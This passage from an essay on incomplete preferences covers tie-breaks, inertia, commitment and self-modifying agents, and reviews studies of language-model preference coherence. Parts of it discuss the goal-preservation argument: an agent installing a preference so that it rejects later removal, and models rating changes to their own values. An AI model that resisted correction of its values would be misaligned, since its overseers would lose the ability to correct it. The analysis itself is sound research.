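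Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet that wins €1 if it rains and loses €1 if it doesn't is worth between −20 and +20 cents to them, and so is the opposite bet. If they follow the inertia rule, they refuse both bets. Someone with a single probability would want one of the two bets, unless that probability were exactly 50%.

Bewley points out that inertia protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps, just as accepting only improvements protects the unanimity agent. But he says inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it. An agent would be just as rational if it chose something it couldn't rank against its initial position.

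It also isn't obvious what the status quo is. Bewley gives three versions of inertia:

- For options the agent had thought impossible, the status quo is whatever it was planning before they appeared.
- For options it expected but can still identify as new, its plan uses them only if every plan without them would be worse than some other plan.
- An agent that can't foresee everything makes rough plans, and abandons them only when it judges this necessary for an improvement.

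None of these protects the agent's present form as such. Suppose the agent is B, has decided to become C tonight, and then gets an offer to become A, which it had thought impossible. Under the first version, it still becomes C. Inertia explains why it keeps to this plan but not why it made it. Bewley's decision maker begins by choosing some undominated plan, and for a program, whoever builds it largely determines that starting choice.

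*Rational status quo* (Wang and Gilboa, 2019) describes another reason for keeping the current choice. Its decision maker considers several theories, including one that the current choice is best, and doesn't change it as long as that theory beats its rivals. This reason suits an agent that is unsure what its options are like. The gaps in the unanimity agent's preferences don't come from ignorance, so it has no such theory.

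### Tie-breaks, coins and shifting attention

A fixed tie-break can make an agent's choices cyclic even when its preferences are not, although it applies only where the agent has no preference. Suppose the agent prefers A to A−, has no preference between B and either of them, and breaks ties by choosing the smaller file. If A− is smaller than B and B is smaller than A, the agent chooses A− over B, B over A, and, by preference, A over A−. Someone could therefore lead it from A to B to A−, which it likes less than A.

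The agent chooses in circles when the tie-break puts A− ahead of A with another successor in between. Six of the 24 possible orders do this. Twelve put A ahead of A− and so are completions of the agent's preferences. The other six put A− immediately ahead of A, which is harmless because the agent's preference between the two overrides the tie-break. A designer who chose the order without looking at the criteria would therefore have a one-in-four chance of producing a circular chooser.

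In *Randomization vs. Selection*, the economist Eric Danan shows that an agent that systematically randomises between options it can't compare may make a series of decisions that loses it money. It can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomising between options it finds equally good doesn't cause such a loss.

The unanimity agent illustrates both results. Suppose it starts as A, is offered B and then A−, and tosses a coin whenever it has a gap. It becomes B with probability 1/2 and then A− with probability 1/2, so it has a one-in-four chance of ending up as A−, the inferior copy of A. If it always selects B over both A and A−, it stops at B. But deliberate selection helps only if the selections fit together, and selecting by file size would take it to A− for certain. An agent that tosses coins could also avoid the loss by remembering which forms it has passed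 up, as Petersen's rule requires.

A program's coin flip also differs from a real one, because most programs calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the developers fix the seed, the agent makes the same "random" choice every time they run it, and they could try different seeds until they got the successor they wanted. Shao (2025) claims in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* that people get a psychological benefit from leaving a choice to a coin that they don't get from other arbitrary methods, but it is hard to see what the corresponding benefit would be for a program.

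Shifts in attention can harm an agent as much as a badly chosen tie-break. Suppose the agent is A, and something draws its attention to criterion 2 just as it is offered B. It accepts. Later, it is thinking about criterion 1 when it is offered A−, and it accepts again because that criterion ranks A− above B. The agent has moved from A to A−, although no single criterion would have led it there.

### Picking, choosing and committing

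Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of decision "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". They distinguished it from choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons. People pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, as when they take one of a row of identical soup cans in a supermarket.

The unanimity agent's decision fits neither description well. The agent has no overall reason to prefer B, so it isn't choosing B over C. But it isn't indifferent either, because each of its criteria gives it a reason to care which one it becomes. A slight improvement to C wouldn't settle its decision, whereas a one-cent discount would settle the choice between two soup cans.

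Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting* that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. The big ones include decisions that transform the person who makes them, which she calls opting. She contrasts opting with conversion and with drifting into a change. Self-modification is transformative by definition, at least when the successor judges differently. An agent that accepts one small update after another without considering where they lead seems to be drifting.

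The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks an agent in this position can do better than pick arbitrarily. On her view, two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. When an agent's existing reasons leave such a choice open, it can commit to one option, and the commitment gives it a new reason. Someone who could be either a lawyer or a poet might commit to poetry, and from then on have more reason to write poems than to practise law.

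But nothing favoured committing to poetry over committing to law. If the unanimity agent commits itself to B, it could just as well have committed itself to C, so it still seems to be picking arbitrarily, now between commitments. And if an agent can create a reason at will, it can seemingly cancel that reason at will too, in which case the reason hardly binds it.

In Chang's defence, a commitment has effects that a pick doesn't. An agent that merely picked B may accept an improved version of A, while one that committed to B has a reason to refuse. The worry about cancelling is also weaker for a program that can rewrite itself. If it carries out the commitment by installing a preference for B over A and C, the goal-preservation argument gives it a reason to reject a later proposal to remove that preference.

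So commitment can make the result last, and in that sense it is more than a pick. But the first objection still seems right about how the agent got there. Installing the preference fills a gap in the agent's old preferences, which didn't favour filling it that way.

### Does the tie-breaker belong to the agent's values?

Suppose the agent always chooses to become successor A because A comes first in the alphabet. If it values coming early in the alphabet, it preferred A all along, so its preferences had no gap. If it doesn't, whoever named the successors decided what it would become, probably without realising it.

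We can test whether a tie-break is one of an agent's values by offering to change it. If the agent would let anyone replace the tie-break, the tie-break isn't one of its values. Suppose we offer to switch from alphabetical to reverse alphabetical order, which would lead the agent to choose C instead of A. An agent that valued alphabetical order would refuse, because it would consider C worse. The unanimity agent has no objection, because it doesn't rank A against C. The same test works for a list order or a random seed.

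Inertia is a harder case, because an agent might value staying as it is. Its preferences would then be complete at any given moment, but it would rank A first when it is A and B first when it is B, so no single ranking of the four successors would describe it. A tie-breaker can therefore be part of an agent's values even if the agent has no single complete ranking.

Someone who knows only what the agent chooses can't apply the test. Bewley notes that if we equate preference with choice, no options are incomparable, because a person who takes x over y either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch. He rejects equating the two because it would imply that people always do what they want, even when they act under threat. In his view, preferences explain only some of an agent's behaviour, and the rest may be erratic without being irrational.

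That view is more plausible for a program whose code we can read. If the code compares three criteria and then consults an alphabetical list, we can see where the comparison ends and the list begins. A system that developers train rather than write may have no such visible boundary, and we then have to distinguish preference from habit by inference from its answers.

### How consistent are language models?

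Researchers have studied large language models more than any other systems of this kind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that these models have coherent preferences, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, or an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled ten answers per prompt.

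They then fitted a utility model that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread, so the model being tested may sometimes choose the outcome with the lower average. The fit was better for larger tested models. In the largest ones, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. This is strong evidence that the answers are not random, but weaker evidence about close decisions, because three outcomes drawn from such a varied list will often be far apart in utility.

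A later study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeats the exercise with seven newer models. It fitted utilities to their choices in four areas, including countries and policies, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But the study also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behavior, which is a reason not to assume that a model would act on its stated ranking.

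In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test. For 100 of the same outcomes, they had a language model write seven versions each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, making an outcome more attractive should never make the model choose it less often. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

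| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason helped more than making them larger, and the middle-sized model did best. The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, gaps in preference alone wouldn't explain these failures. An agent that ignored an improvement would choose the better version exactly as often as the original, and so would pass. It would fail only if something like a coin toss made the rate vary.

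Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation much like the three-criteria example. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model's answers came from one ranking plus the same kind of noise for every item, and it chose X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule far too often for chance to explain. For example, when a runaway car had to hit someone, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

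The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues allows the noise to differ between outcomes, so it could account for some of these violations. It couldn't produce the cycle in the car example, because in the model the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted models' answers better than a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They suggest that a model contains many perspectives from its training data and that each answer draws on one of them. If so, a model's choice of successor would depend on which perspective it happened to draw on.

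Chawla and colleagues' results on factual questions are a reason to be cautious about treating these rankings as values. Describing how OLMo 3 7B compared city populations took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, even though each comparison has one right answer. Multiple rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values. The paper claims only that the models behave *as if* they drew on such rankings.

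### Order, sampling and context

Some models answer "A" regardless of which outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, though it consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. They interpret "always pick A" as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't offer that option. They therefore count it as an even split, which makes their utility models fit much better.

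The evidence fits a preferential gap as well as it fits a tie. GPT-4o switched when the sum more than tripled, but a large enough improvement would end a gap too. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether it switched at $3,001. Ties and gaps can both produce an even split, so a utility function fitted to such data will show ties where the model may have gaps. Mazeika and colleagues also treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that consistently broke ties by content would look equally decisive.

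If someone asked a model once which of two successors to install, a habit of always picking "A" would decide the outcome, whatever the habit expresses. In their uncertain comparisons, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", so the two could choose different successors from the same prompt even if they valued the same things.

Sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, can also settle the choice. If a model gives "A" a probability of 55% and "B" 45%, it picks "A" only slightly more often than "B" at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0. The average utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted hardly changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99, but a decision made only once isn't averaged over many answers, so the setting can still change it.

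Findings differ on how much wording and context affect models' preferences. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings and long stretches of unrelated programming text. But *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which scores for cultural values were highly unstable across formats and phrasings, and work by Shu and colleagues in which reversing the order of the answers made models less consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which developers deploy a model reshapes its preferences. These results are compatible if superficial changes matter little on average but a change of role or task draws attention to different considerations. An instruction that mentions speed could then settle a model's choice, as attention to one criterion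 does for the unanimity agent.

Consistency is also a problem when models judge on someone else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that models' estimates of what offers are worth to a person don't fit one stable utility in dollars. A developer who used a model to break ties according to a user's wishes would also face this problem.

### Asking models about changes to themselves

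Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to evaluate futures in which the models' preferences had changed. For pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, they described a future in which it ranked them the other way round, and added these descriptions to the list of outcomes. They checked whether the model rated a reversal lower when the original preference was stronger. Larger models showed more of this pattern. The researchers add that this result doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

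This is roughly what the goal-preservation argument predicts for an agent with a utility function. It has little bearing on gaps in preferences, because reversing a preference isn't the same as acquiring one where there was none. A more relevant test would describe to the model a future in which it prefers one of two outcomes it had previously left unranked, and check whether it objects.

In an earlier experiment on cyclic preferences, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date, using Dominion, a card game in which players compete to build the best deck. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, they asked each model which card in every pair it preferred. They then searched the answers for cycles and asked the model whether it wanted to modify its preferences to remove a particular cycle.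 They used three phrasings, each in a "keep" and a "remove" version, to guard against effects of wording.

GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, always chose to remove them under all six prompts. Lucassen and colleagues took this as a preliminary sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them.

That decision is easier than the majority agent's because cards are a means of winning the game. A cycle among them is probably a mistake about what helps, and a player can correct it by thinking harder about the game. The majority agent has no further aim that could show one of its three preferences to be a mistake. GPT-4 also only had to say whether a cycle should be removed, not which preference it would give up, and it would not be affected by the result.
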